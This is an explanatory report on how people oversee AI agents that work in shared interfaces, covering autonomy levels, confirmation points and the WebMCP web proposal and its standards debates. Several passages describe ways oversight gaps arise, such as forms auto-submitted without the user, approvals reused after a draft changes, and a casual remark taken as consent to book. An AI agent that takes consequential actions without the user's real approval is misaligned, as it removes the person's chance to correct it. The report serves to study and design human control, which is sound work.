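# Human review and control when AI agents work in shared user interfaces

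## Agents that work in the same interface as their users

In this report, an agent is an AI system that pursues a user's goal by taking a series of actions in software and choosing each step itself. A computer-use agent does this through the software's graphical interface, reading the screen or page and then clicking and typing much as a person would. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine such agents that companies and research groups announced in 2024 and 2025 for desktops, web browsers and phones. Some agents work in the same page their user has open, so the user can watch the agent fill in a field, correct the entry, refuse the next step or take back control of the mouse. How much control this gives the user depends on when they can step in during the agent's work.

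### One cycle of an agent's work

Computer-use agents run on a short loop. In OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, it has five steps. An application sends the task to the AI model, reads the actions that the model returns, carries them out in order, and sends back a picture of the changed screen. It repeats this until the model returns no more actions. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write the same cycle as two expressions:

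a_t ~ π(· | q, h_t)

(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = S(s_t, a_t)

Here q is the task, h_t is the history of the agent's observations and actions up to step t, and π is the agent, which draws an action a_t from a probability distribution. The software S carries out the action, moves from state s_t to s_{t+1}, and returns a new observation o_{t+1}, usually a screenshot. No term represents a person who edits the page between steps. The agent learns of such an edit only if the next observation shows it.

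The documentation for Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes this loop as "repeated without user input". A person can still intervene, because the model only proposes a click and ordinary program code performs it. The application can pause before the click to ask for the user's approval. According to Google's developer documentation, if the user refuses, the application sends the model different feedback or ends the session.

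Agents are taking more actions before they check the screen again. Anthropic explains in *Build production agents with computer use* that, with the general release of its tool, the model can take several actions per turn instead of one, which saves time and calls. Aggarwal and Welleck let their agent send up to 16 inputs before the next screenshot. Someone watching a batch of that size may see several fields filled at once, and the agent will not notice a correction until the batch is over.

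### What makes an interface shared

An agent can do many of the same jobs without opening a page, by sending requests directly to a company's servers through an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that a program can call. In *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods for adding a one-hour meeting to Google Calendar. An agent using the API creates the meeting with a single call. An agent using the graphical interface opens the calendar, finds the day, fills in the fields and clicks to save. This is slower, but a person can follow each click and typed word on the screen and interrupt, whereas with the API the user typically sees only the outcome.

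Zhang and colleagues also rated agents that work through the screen as less reliable, because a moved button or a pop-up could disrupt them. Aggarwal and Welleck later gave the same model the same tasks through both routes and found scores within four points of each other, with the screen ahead on two of four task sets. Their tasks were navigation and image segmentation, which are very different from filling in office forms, but they cite other work with a similar result for the strongest agents on ordinary software. The choice between the two routes therefore depends less on reliability than it did in early 2025, and more on speed and on what a person can see.

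A shared interface is a page or application that the person and the agent can both see and act on during the same task. An agent that uses a browser on a remote machine is as hidden as an API call if the person can't see or act in that browser. OpenAI lets developers run agents in the user's own browser or in one that OpenAI hosts. An agent can share an interface without using screenshots. Some agents read the page's text and controls, and under WebMCP, a proposed web standard, a page would offer its functions and forms to an agent as named tools.

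### The timesheet and the four points of control

Suppose a contractor who works for several clients asks an agent to fill in her weekly timesheet from her calendar, which contains most of the information needed. Each row lists the date, hours and client for one piece of work, and these entries determine which client pays for which hours. One calendar entry reads only "Design review, 2 h", but two clients have design work under way. If the agent picks the wrong client, the row will look no different from a correct one.

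The contractor can act at four points:

1. Before the work, she can read the agent's plan and change it, for example by telling it to leave a row blank wherever the calendar names no client.
2. During the work, she can pause the agent or take over. Takeover means that the person controls the interface directly while the agent waits.
3. At the consequential action, she can give or refuse confirmation. A consequential action is one that is hard to undo or affects other people, such as paying, sending or deleting; here it is the click that submits the timesheet. Confirmation is a person's explicit approval of one specific action before it takes effect.
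4. Afterwards, she can review the result, with the help of the action trace if there is one. The trace is the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that an agent shows so that a person can check its work.

Existing systems have all four. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes plan editing, browser takeover, action approval and a check of the final answer in Magentic-UI, a research agent for the browser. Cheng and colleagues' survey of designs lists much the same controls and adds a way to revert to earlier steps, which relates to the fourth point. In an OpenAI practice exercise for developers, the user approves the submission of a fictional reservation form and then checks the saved result.

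A contractor's control over her timesheet depends on when she reviews the agent's work. A plan contains no entries yet, so if she approves "assign each meeting to a client", she has not approved the client the agent will choose for the design review. While the agent works, she can easily change any cell. After the timesheet has gone out, she may still find a mistake, but it may already be on a client's invoice, and she needs someone else's help to correct it.

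In cooperative mode, the agent does part of a task and the person keeps defined points of review, confirmation or control. For the timesheet, this means at least that the contractor either submits it herself or confirms the submission before it goes out. In autonomous operation, the agent completes the task without the person confirming any step. The third point disappears, and usually the first does too. A pause button may remain on the screen, and the contractor can always look at the result later.

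Engineers often describe this difference by saying that a person is in the loop, meaning nothing proceeds without them, or on the loop, meaning they watch and may intervene. If the contractor goes to lunch while she is in the loop at the submit button, the timesheet waits for her. If she is on the loop, the agent submits it with the design review under the wrong client. She can also be on the loop while the agent fills in the fields and in the loop when it is ready to submit. Writers on agents do not always distinguish the terms. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues count the option of browser takeover as a human-in-the-loop feature, although the agent carries on if nobody uses it. In *Interaction-Driven Browsing*, Yun and Jang (2025) propose a more demanding cycle in which the agent keeps suggesting next steps and the user keeps steering. They object that most browser agents execute one instruction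 and stop, which leaves a user whose goal is still vague with little to steer. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it with users.

### Direct manipulation, delegation and mixed initiative

The argument over how much of this work to hand to agents is older than language models. The computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated it at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, act in small reversible steps and see the effect within about a tenth of a second. He argued that people are willing to take responsibility for their actions when they understand the display and can predict what it will do, and that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermines that responsibility.

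Maes replied that the web had grown too large and changeable, and its users too untrained, for people to control everything themselves. She argued that people delegate when they have too much to handle. She compared this to letting a mechanic decide how to repair her car, which she does not mind as long as the car works. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods this way. The owner of a CD might set an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a deadline of two months, and let the agent negotiate.

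Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, since an agent "interacts with the application just like you interact with the application" and the user still needs a good interface to bypass it. She also insisted that users must understand what an agent does and never feel out of control, and Shneiderman said he might have written her slide himself. They differed partly because they were considering different kinds of tasks. Maes had chosen applications where errors do little harm, such as film recommendations, because she thought it very hard to build agents that are always right. Shneiderman, asked about cockpits and control rooms, answered that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency. A timesheet falls between these cases, because most of its rows are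 trivial but one of them can charge the wrong company.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research tried to combine the two approaches. He set out twelve principles for software in which the person and the program can each take the next step. They include asking the user when the user's goal is unclear, doing less but doing it correctly, and expecting the user to finish or refine the result. His test system, LookOut, is a close ancestor of the timesheet agent. It read an incoming email, looked for the date and time of a meeting, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user then edited and saved. If it could not determine a time, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user.

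LookOut had to decide when to step in at all, and Horvitz treated this as a problem of expected utility. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the user has a certain goal G. The system can act (A) or do nothing (¬A), and each of the four combinations has a utility between 0 and 1:

eu(A) = p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G)

eu(¬A) = p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G)

The system should act when the first sum is larger. Setting the two equal gives the threshold

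p* = L / (L + B)

where L = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) is the loss from an unwanted action and B = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) the benefit of a wanted one. Some invented numbers for the timesheet show how it behaves. Let a wanted action be worth 1, a missed one 0.4, and rightly doing nothing 1. Opening a draft that the contractor did not want is a small nuisance, worth 0.8, so L is 0.2, B is 0.6 and the agent should act once p exceeds 0.25. Submitting a timesheet that she did not want submitted is worth 0, and the threshold rises to 0.625.

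The agent can also ask the user before acting. If asking has a utility of 0.9 whether or not she has the goal, then for the submission the agent should do nothing when the probability that she has the goal is below about 0.17, ask when it is between 0.17 and 0.9, and act without asking only when it is above 0.9. Horvitz added that designers or users can set such thresholds directly instead of calculating them from utilities.

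The calculation covers only one way an agent can go wrong, because p is the probability that the user wants the service. An agent can be almost certain that the contractor wants her timesheet submitted and still have the design review under the wrong client. LookOut addressed that second risk by leaving the user to save the appointment. Horvitz reported how long several users read a message before turning to the calendar, but not how often they noticed a wrong guess.

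### Five roles for the user

Researchers on automation have long graded how much a machine does by itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. For agents, it adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user. The levels apply to the timesheet as follows.

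| Level and role | What happens to the timesheet | What the contractor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | She fills in the rows; the agent looks up a meeting or suggests a client when she asks | Everything; the agent executes nothing without her |
| 2, collaborator | They divide the rows; the agent takes the clear calendar entries and she takes the doubtful ones | Edit the plan and any entry, take over at any time, confirm, review |
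| 3, consultant | The agent fills in the whole sheet and asks which client the design review was for | Comment on the plan, pause, request changes, confirm, review |
| 4, approver | The agent chooses the client itself and stops only for a login or before it submits | Supply the password, confirm or refuse, review |
| 5, observer | The agent fills in and submits the sheet every week | Read the log, switch the agent off |

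A user at level 2, the collaborator, can take over and edit the work directly, while a user at level 3, the consultant, may only be able to send the agent messages. Level 3 therefore fits badly with a shared interface, where a user who can click in the page can always change a cell. At level 3 the agent asks the user for missing information, such as "Which client was this for?" At level 4 it guesses the client and asks the user, now an approver, "Submit these hours?"

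The names of these levels are easy to misread. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, lists them alongside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" and "collaborator" are roles of the AI rather than the user. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, at level 2, although "operator" is their name for level 1.

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. To show this, they describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request. A very capable agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy, and a simple program that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot. The claim holds for the choices a developer makes, and it matters for the timesheet because no one has to remove the confirmation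 when the model improves. It fits less well with the test they propose for assigning levels. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement step by step until the agent reaches a set success rate. The amount of involvement it needed determines its level. A more capable agent needs less involvement, so the test assigns it a higher level whatever its developer intended.

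Feng and colleagues also warn against assuming that a lower level is safer. They argue that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs a user's simple approval to do so. For example, a contractor who approves every timesheet without reading it is an approver at level 4, but her clients receive the same invoices as they would at level 5.

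## The agent fills in the form and the person submits it

WebMCP is a proposed standard for offering a page's forms and functions to agents as tools. By default, the agent fills in a form and the person presses Submit, so the contractor can approve a timesheet entry before it is submitted. If the site's developer adds the `toolautosubmit` attribute to the form's HTML, the browser submits the form as soon as the agent has supplied the values, and the contractor may only find the entry afterwards.

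### A standard meant for cooperative work

Engineers at Microsoft and Google published the WebMCP proposal in August 2025. Its explainer, *WebMCP* (Walderman, Lee and colleagues, 2025), makes cooperative work the first goal, with users handing tasks to an agent while keeping the page in view and under their control. It lists fully autonomous agents that work without human oversight as a non-goal, and it also excludes headless browsing, in which a browser runs without a visible window.

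In one WebMCP example, a user called Jen designs a flyer for a yard sale in an online graphics program. The agent changes the headline and makes three versions of the flyer, and the program shows the agent's edits as a batch of uncommitted changes that she can undo. When she wants ten prints, the agent prepares the order, but the site takes her to its checkout page, where she reviews the order and submits it herself. In another example, a programmer asks the agent to correct the same small mistake across several files, then accepts, modifies or rejects the suggested edits. The site's developers have to build the undo function and the checkout page because WebMCP does not supply them.

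The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, carries a notice that it is neither a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard nor on the way to becoming one. Google is already testing WebMCP in public through an "origin trial" from Chrome 149 onwards, in which sites can sign up to use it with their real visitors (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

A developer can create a tool in two ways. The declarative method adds a few attributes to an ordinary HTML form. The imperative method registers a JavaScript function, which can do anything the page's own code can do. By default, only the declarative method requires the person to press a Submit button.

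### The timesheet form, step by step

Suppose the contractor's timesheet site takes one row at a time. Its author could turn the form into a tool like this:

```html
<form toolname="addTimesheetRow"
      tooldescription="Adds one piece of work to this week's timesheet.">

  <label for="date">Date</label>
  <input type="date" id="date" name="date" required>

  <label for="client">Client</label>
  <select id="client" name="client" required
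          toolparamdescription="The client who will pay for this work.">
    <option value="c17">Northgate Dental</option>
    <option value="c22">Harbour Books</option>
  </select>

  <label for="hours">Hours</label>
  <input type="number" id="hours" name="hours" min="0.25" step="0.25" required>

  <button type="submit">Add row</button>
</form>
```

Without the three attributes that begin with "tool", this would be an ordinary web form. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Declarative API*, explain what Chrome does with them:

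1. The browser registers the form as a tool because it has both a `toolname` and a `tooldescription`. If the author removes either one, the tool disappears.
2. The browser translates the form into a structured description for the agent. This gives the name and type of each field, marks the required ones and lists the two values that the Client field allows. Where a field has no `toolparamdescription`, the browser uses the visible label.
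3. The agent calls `addTimesheetRow` and supplies the values, for instance 6 October, client c17 and 2 hours.
4. The browser brings the form into focus and fills in the fields. The form stays visible.
5. The browser notifies the page with an event called `toolactivated` and highlights the form. Chrome's default style draws a thin dashed line around the form in blue and another around the Submit button in red.
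6. Nothing more happens until the contractor acts. She can correct a field, press the button, or cancel, in which case the page receives a `toolcancel` event.
7. Once she has submitted the form, the page can send a result back to the agent, such as a message that it has added the row.

When the agent fills in the form and the person submits it, she confirms at the right moment, because she can see every value before it takes effect and change any of them without explaining herself to the agent. She also confirms with the button she would have used anyway, so she doesn't have to learn a separate dialog.

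The highlighting is less helpful. It shows that an agent has filled in the form, but it marks all the fields alike, so the doubtful client for the design review looks as certain as the date. The list of allowed values stops the agent from inventing a client, but not from choosing the wrong one. Because the field is required, an agent that can't tell which client it was has to ask her or guess. The site's author could reduce this risk by adding a "Not sure" option, or by using the `toolactivated` event to display a reminder beside the Client field. The author can restyle the highlighting's dashed lines, and the documentation doesn't require the new style to be easy to see.

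### Submission without the person

For a week with fifteen rows, the person has to press the button fifteen times. The author can remove this step by adding `toolautosubmit` to the form's opening tag, so that a single call from the agent fills in and submits the form.

Google's timesheet example does this. Klepper (2026), in *How WebMCP fits in user journeys*, imagines a law firm that has hired a contractor to build its website, and a software company that wants to let contractors and attorneys record their hours through an agent. The form asks for a date, one of four task categories, a duration of 30 to 600 minutes, and a few details of the work. Klepper says the form is meant to help the firm bill the right amount to the right department. With `toolautosubmit` in the first tag, an entry in the wrong category goes into the timesheet before the contractor has seen it.

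The example has some protection against this. The button is labeled "Update timesheet", so the contractor may be able to correct the entry before anyone pays for it, and the description of the details field mentions a review by a manager. But both checks come after the entry is submitted, and the manager, unlike the contractor, may not know what the meeting was about.

Klepper uses the same attribute in a form that searches for used cars, where it makes sense. A buyer who gets the wrong list can search again, and confirming every search would be a nuisance. The attribute works the same way on both forms, so only the author's judgement determines where it is appropriate.

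The site's author, not the user, sets `toolautosubmit`. Klepper and Beaufort describe no setting that lets the contractor insist on pressing the button herself. The agent's developer can still have it ask her before it calls the tool. If neither the site nor the agent requires her approval, she moves from approver to observer on Feng and colleagues' scale without choosing to. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the agent developer's choice, but under WebMCP each site's author makes part of that choice. The same agent, with the same settings, can therefore wait for her on one timesheet site and submit without her on another.

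### What the agentInvoked flag records

A site may want to know whether an agent took part in a submission, for example to show a summary page or keep a record. The browser therefore attaches a true-or-false value, `agentInvoked`, to the event the page receives when someone submits the form. Klepper and Beaufort write that the browser sets this value to true whenever an AI agent "triggers" the form.

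With `toolautosubmit`, the meaning of `agentInvoked` is clear because the agent's call also submits the form. In the default mode, the agent calls the tool and the contractor presses the button, so it is less obvious which of them triggered the submission. The sample code suggests it was the agent, because it returns a result to the agent only if `agentInvoked` is true. If the value became false whenever a person pressed Submit, this code would never return a result in the default mode, and the agent would not learn whether the submission had gone through. Developers should therefore expect the flag to be true when an agent fills in a form and a person checks and submits it, but they should test this in the browser version they are using, since WebMCP is still changing.

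On that reading, the flag records only that an agent started the process, not who pressed the button, whether the contractor changed anything, or whether she looked at the form. A site could detect changes by saving the values when the `toolactivated` event arrives and comparing them with the values she submits. If the client has changed from c17 to c22, she has corrected the agent. If nothing has changed, the site still can't tell whether she checked any of the fields.

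An agent may also have filled in the form when the value is false. Walderman and colleagues note that an agent can still operate the page by clicking and typing, even when tools are available. The site would then receive what looks like an ordinary submission. Anyone who later has to establish who was responsible for an entry will need other evidence besides this flag.

### How a tool asks for the person in the middle of a task

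An imperative tool has no Submit button to wait for. Its function runs when the agent calls it, and the person takes part only if the agent asks her beforehand or the developer has written a question into the function. The first version of the programming interface, in Walderman, Nolan and colleagues (2025), *WebMCP API Proposal*, has a command for this called `requestUserInteraction`. Their example is a tool that buys a product. For the contractor's weekly submission, it might look like this:

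```js
async function submitWeek({ week }, agent) {
  const agreed = await agent.requestUserInteraction(async () =>
    confirm(`Submit ${hoursPerClient(week)} for payment?`)
  );
  if (!agreed) throw new Error("The contractor did not submit the timesheet.");
  return sendTimesheet(week);
}
```

The agent calls `submitWeek`, which pauses at its second line while the page shows a dialog. If the contractor clicks OK, the page sends the timesheet. If she clicks Cancel, the agent receives an error and the timesheet remains unsent. A function can show several such dialogs during one task.

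The question's usefulness depends on what the developer puts in it. This dialog lists the hours for each client, so the contractor might notice that the design review is in the wrong total. The dialog in the original example shows only the product's identification number, without a name or price, so a buyer could hardly tell whether the agent had chosen the right item. That example is only sample code, but developers tend to copy such code.

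Most tools in the Chrome trial are imperative. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the record of a review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, includes figures that Dominic Farolino of Google, one of the proposal's main contacts, gave in August 2026. Developers had registered imperative tools about 172 million times and declarative ones about 20,000 times. The declarative count is uncertain, because the minutes of a call the day before have Farolino putting it at a couple of million. Even at that higher figure, imperative registrations lead by more than eighty to one. A page can register its tools again each time it loads, so a few busy sites could account for much of the total. Still, the default in which the person presses Submit covers only a small part of WebMCP use today.

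Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP and AI agents* tells developers that the user "stays in the loop for permission and confirmation". For imperative tools, this is true only where someone has added a prompt asking the user to confirm. Chrome's main page on WebMCP says that developers "can" include a confirmation dialog for sensitive actions such as purchases, so they decide whether to add one.

When a dialog asks for approval, the draft can also change between the person's answer and the agent's action. Say the contractor approves a timesheet of 38 hours, and the agent then notices a missing meeting and adds a row. If her approval remains valid, it covers a timesheet she has not seen. Chrome for Developers' *Build your user's agentic workflows with WebMCP tools* (2026), a Google guide last updated on 30 October, advises sites to bind each approval of a consequential action to the exact draft.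 The site stores the approval with a version number, a scope, an expiry time and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the draft's contents. Any edit must cancel the approval. The guide also advises sites to reject duplicate requests, which could easily arise in a shared interface if the agent submits a form and the person then presses the button.

Another example in the same guide is much less strict about approval. A business traveller looks at three flights and tells the agent that "the morning one on Delta looks good". The agent books it at once, and the site shows the confirmation. The remark counts as approval, although it could just as well have been the start of a question about the price.

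### From requestUserInteraction to requestUserInput

With `requestUserInteraction`, the page shows the question and collects the answer, and the agent sees only the tool's final result. This works only if the person is looking at the page. If the browser runs on a server and the person is giving instructions through a chat application on her phone, the dialog opens on a screen that nobody sees.

The Community Group discussed this problem on 14 May 2026. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Brandon Walderman of Microsoft explained that the command would have to carry more information so that the agent's own software could determine what to show the user. He pointed to elicitation, a feature of Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), on which WebMCP's tools are modelled. An MCP server has no screen of its own either, and it uses elicitation to request information from the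 user through the agent.

Walderman then proposed replacing the command with a new one, `requestUserInput`, which would have three modes. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) of 11 June records the discussion.

| Mode | Where the contractor answers | What the agent learns | Status after the June call |
|---|---|---|---|
| "interactive" | In the timesheet page itself | The result that the tool returns | The group agreed to specify it first |
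| "form" | In a form that the agent's software displays, such as a chat window | The software can read the answer, even if the language model does not | Still under discussion |
| "url" | On a separate web page that she opens, for example on her phone | Nothing of what she enters there | Still under discussion |

The "url" mode is meant for passwords, payment details and other sensitive information that should not pass through an agent. Alex Nahas, who had raised the problem of users outside the browser, said that security was the reason MCP has elicitation. The "form" mode gives weaker protection because, as Walderman explained, its answers bypass the language model but remain visible to the software around it.

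Farolino doubted that the web needed either of these two modes. He argued that a page can already show a form or open another page, and that agent makers have their own ways of asking users questions. MCP needed a "form" mode only because its servers have no HTML. He did see some value in sending the user somewhere the agent is not operating. Walderman suggested treating a "url" request as a hint, so that a local browser opens the page directly and a remote one forwards the address to the user. Farolino replied that a browser cannot always detect that an agent is controlling it.

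The group chose to start by specifying the mode that most resembles the old command. This mode helps the contractor who has the timesheet open, but it doesn't yet help the one on her phone.

### Double questions and abusive ones

If the agent asks the contractor whether to submit her hours and the page then opens a dialog with the same question, she has to confirm twice. The group discussed how to avoid this on 11 December 2025, and the minutes, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025), show why it is difficult. The site cannot reliably detect whether the agent has already asked, and the agent cannot count on the site to ask. The contractor is not asked at all if each leaves the question to the other.

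One solution is to let the browser ask on behalf of both. Victor Huang of Microsoft described a permission dialog that the browser would show at the site's request, like existing ones but specific to particular tools. People tend to trust browser dialogs, so the group worried that a malicious site could put its own text in one. Johann Hofmann of Google suggested that the specification could require agents to get consent, but added that web specifications do not prescribe a particular user interface. James Garbutt, a developer taking part as an individual, objected that someone could install a community-built program that calls the tools without asking. Walderman accepted that this workaround would always exist, but thought a rule for browsers would still protect the great majority of people, who do not install such programs.

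The group had decided in November that it needed a threat model, a systematic account of who might attack whom and how, before it could settle the browser's role in consent. A first draft existed by 20 August, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) of that date.

In May, Huang questioned whether sites should ask users at all. He argued that a user who has told the agent what she wants has already decided, and that pressing developers to use `requestUserInteraction` forces one style of interface on them. This argument is convincing when the user has specified everything that matters. But the contractor who says "submit my timesheet" has not decided who pays for the design review, and a dialog that shows the totals may be her only chance to decide.

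Sites can also ask too often. Benjamin VanderSloot wanted a guarantee that the user would always see a call to `requestUserInteraction`, but pointed out in the same discussion that an abusive site could keep "hammering away" with requests. Walderman passed on a similar warning from a colleague at Google and suggested that a more structured command would make such abuse easier to control. Guaranteeing that every request is shown would let a hostile page wear the user down, but a browser allowed to suppress some requests might hide an important one.

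### Users who are not in front of the page

People have used WebMCP in other ways despite the non-goals of August 2025. By May 2026, the internet company Cloudflare had added experimental support for it to its headless Chrome product, with a window through which a person can step in. Nahas asked the group whether someone who is present but directing the browser from outside still counts as a human in the loop. In September, the web agency Liip reported in *ChatGPT now speaks WebMCP* that ChatGPT had begun to call its tools. A user who asked about cardboard collection on a street in Zurich received the date in the chat. The user never looks at the page where the tool ran, which would matter for a timesheet but does not matter for a question like this.

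Chrome for Developers now describes WebMCP as mainly for work in a local browser with a human in the loop, though headless use is possible. Farolino went further in his call with the TAG, saying that the programming interface cannot verify whether a human is in control, that this is up to whoever builds the product, and that the group therefore treats both cases mostly alike. WebMCP is thus intended for cooperative work, but nothing in the technology enforces this. An unattended agent can also use the tools that a page registers for a contractor at her desk.

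### The argument over reversibility hints

To ask the person only about consequential actions, a browser or agent needs to know which tools perform them. WebMCP lets a site label a tool with `readOnlyHint`, which means the tool only reads data. Any other tool may change something, and the label doesn't distinguish a tool that saves a draft from one that pays an invoice.

Hofmann proposed a finer label in May 2026. He observed that people like to undo things when they explore an interface, and thought agents should be able to do the same. "Reversible" seemed to him the best term, because drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not. He then raised a harder example, a calendar invitation sent to other people. The sender can delete it in a second, but the guests have already received it. Hofmann considered a label for actions that other people can notice. Huang thought an invitation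 could be both "consequential" and "destructive", which is MCP's term, but feared developers would apply "consequential" too loosely.

An action can be consequential because it is hard to undo or because it affects other people, and often only one of these is true. In the timesheet, adding a row is easy to undo and affects nobody else. Submitting the week affects the clients immediately, even if the site has a "withdraw" button. A single label for reversibility would put both actions in the same class.

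The group also disagreed about whether the label was meant for the model or the browser. Farolino suggested that the developer could write the warning into the tool's description for the agent's language model to take into account. Hofmann objected that the label was meant for the browser, which should be able to withhold certain tools when the model is less trusted. Huang added that a browser can use a fixed label to reliably restrict an agent to read-only tools while it does research. A warning in the description works only if the model interprets it correctly. For control by a person, Hofmann and Huang have the better argument, because the label is useful in exactly those cases where the model has misunderstood something.

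The discussion of hints ended with a resolution to identify use cases for them. *WebMCP*, a third-party reference on specification.website, lists a `consequentialHint` for bookings, payments and deletions as if it were already part of the interface. Google's guide of 30 October mentions only `readOnlyHint` and a label for untrusted content, and it tells sites to enforce their rules in their own code instead of relying on either. The site's developer writes the hints, so a careless or dishonest developer can mark a payment as harmless.

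### The case for WebMCP

Proponents mainly argue that agents that click and type their way through pages are slow and expensive, and make mistakes that a direct call avoids. Most of the evidence is in W3C TAG's review thread. Farolino cited tests by independent developers in which WebMCP was four to five times faster than operating the page and used a third to an eighth of the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Idan Levin, whose company has published a benchmark, reported that the page-operating methods cost about five to ten times as much per task. Both men have an interest in the result. Aggarwal and Welleck found that agents can do about as well through the screen as through direct calls, though in rather different tasks. This suggests that the advantage of direct calls in speed and cost is better established than their advantage in reliability.

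None of these figures measuses how well a person can follow the work, and part of the saving comes from removing steps she could have watched. When the agent calls a tool, she sees what the site's developer chose to show. According to Chrome's documentation, tools run visibly on the page, and the tools in the proposal's examples update the screen, but a JavaScript function can also change data without displaying anything.

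Yoav Weiss, who is introducing WebMCP on a large number of online shops, argued that HTML alone was not enough. The shops' tools search a catalogue, manage orders and look up store policies, and he saw no feasible way to define a standard HTML element for every such function in advance. Farolino added that many tasks, such as filtering a list or placing an overlay on a photograph, do not fit a form. He also asked critics to separate WebMCP from the dangers of agents in general. An agent can type a social security number into a pizza order on any web page, and no programming interface within one page can prevent that.

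### WebKit's opposition and Mozilla's position

The team behind WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, formally opposed WebMCP in June 2026. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes the statement by Mike Wyrzykowski. He argues that if an agent has trouble using a site, the page's markup doesn't describe it well enough, and the remedy is to improve HTML and ARIA, a set of attributes that describe parts of a page to screen readers and other assistive technology. These improvements would help people with disabilities as well as agents.

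hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* also objects that the tools may be unreliable. The agent chooses a tool by its name and description, and WebMCP's own specification states that there is "no guarantee" that a tool does what its description claims. If the description of `submitWeek` read "saves a draft", the agent could not discover the error before submitting the timesheet. This is a sound objection to trusting the tools, but buttons have the same weakness, since one labelled "Save draft" can submit the form instead.

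The Community Group had considered using ARIA for the declarative method and rejected it in November 2025, because site owners might write ARIA attributes for agents and make their pages worse for the people who depend on those attributes. Matthew Atkinson, a member of the TAG who has followed the accessibility questions, told his colleagues in June that some sites were already doing this.

*WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026) reports that, in Google's response to WebKit, the proposal's author asked whether WebKit would accept WebMCP if it had only the declarative method, and what changes short of removing the imperative method would make it acceptable. The first question is more interesting for human control, because a version of WebMCP limited to forms would keep the agent's work in fields that the person can see and, unless the page's author adds `toolautosubmit`,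 leave her to submit the form.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has been more favourable. In mid-June, one of its reviewers proposed a neutral position. Farolino wrote in August that Mozilla agreed something beyond HTML was needed and supported the imperative method in particular. On 9 October, he wrote that the two sides were working on changes to the interface. He expected Mozilla to publish a new position afterwards. Because Farolino is a proponent, it is safer to assume that Mozilla is interested but not committed.

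### The review by the Technical Architecture Group

The TAG examines whether new proposals fit the architecture of the web. Marcos Cáceres, a member who had also contributed to WebKit's position, opened the review on 11 June 2026, before the proponents were ready to request one. He told his colleagues that WebMCP might have the most significant effect on the web's architecture he had seen. Christian Liebel, another member, was positive from the start and thought developers would find the interface natural.

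When the TAG met the proponents in August, Atkinson said that the specification promises collaboration between people and agents but defines an interface that agents can call and users cannot see. He asked why the group had not begun with the declarative method, which is simpler and safer. Farolino answered with his point about tasks that are not forms. On security, Atkinson accepted that agents already cause problems without WebMCP, but said that anything built into the web platform should improve on the present situation. Sarah Drasner, speaking for the proposal, replied that WebMCP does, because agents now have to work from the raw contents of pages, while a tool can at least declare that it only reads.

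The members could not agree on a verdict. In September, Liebel recommended that they report "no consensus" and set out both views. Cáceres pointed out that WebMCP still lacked a permission layer and that its authors knew this. In October, the members considered the labels "proceed with caution" and "concerns, non-blocking", after some of them noted that other groups tended to read the word "satisfied" in an older label and ignore the word "concerns". Farolino asked them to wait for Mozilla's new position and for the W3C's annual meeting in Dublin at the end of the month.

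On 26 October, Liebel published the group's thinking so far, noting that it was not a resolution. The comment acknowledges that agents can be slow, brittle and expensive and that WebMCP addresses this. It then lists concerns that WebMCP's authors ought to deal with before it ships. The first is that pages will gain functions that only agents can reach, which could lead to a "web for agents" that people can no longer use in the ordinary way. Users might not even know which tools a page offers unless they ask the agent. Some members also fear that page authors will lose the incentive to make their pages accessible, and they want the declarative method complete before the imperative one ships. The TAG plans a separate document on agents in browsers generally, including security and privacy risks and how users delegate their identity to an agent.

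## Planning together and taking over during a task

With the default WebMCP form, the contractor first sees the agent's work after it has filled in the fields. Co-planning and co-tasking let her intervene earlier. In co-planning, the agent proposes a list of steps, which she edits before the agent carries them out. In co-tasking, she and the agent work in the same browser, where she can pause the agent, do part of the work herself and hand control back. Magentic-UI, the research agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe, offers both. The paper *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) explains the agent's design and reports several tests.

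### How Magentic-UI makes and changes a plan

Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research, shows the agent's messages beside a live browser. Several agents share the work. The Orchestrator draws up the plan and assigns its steps, WebSurfer operates the browser, and two others write code and handle files. The Orchestrator treats the user as a team member, so it can assign steps to the user too.

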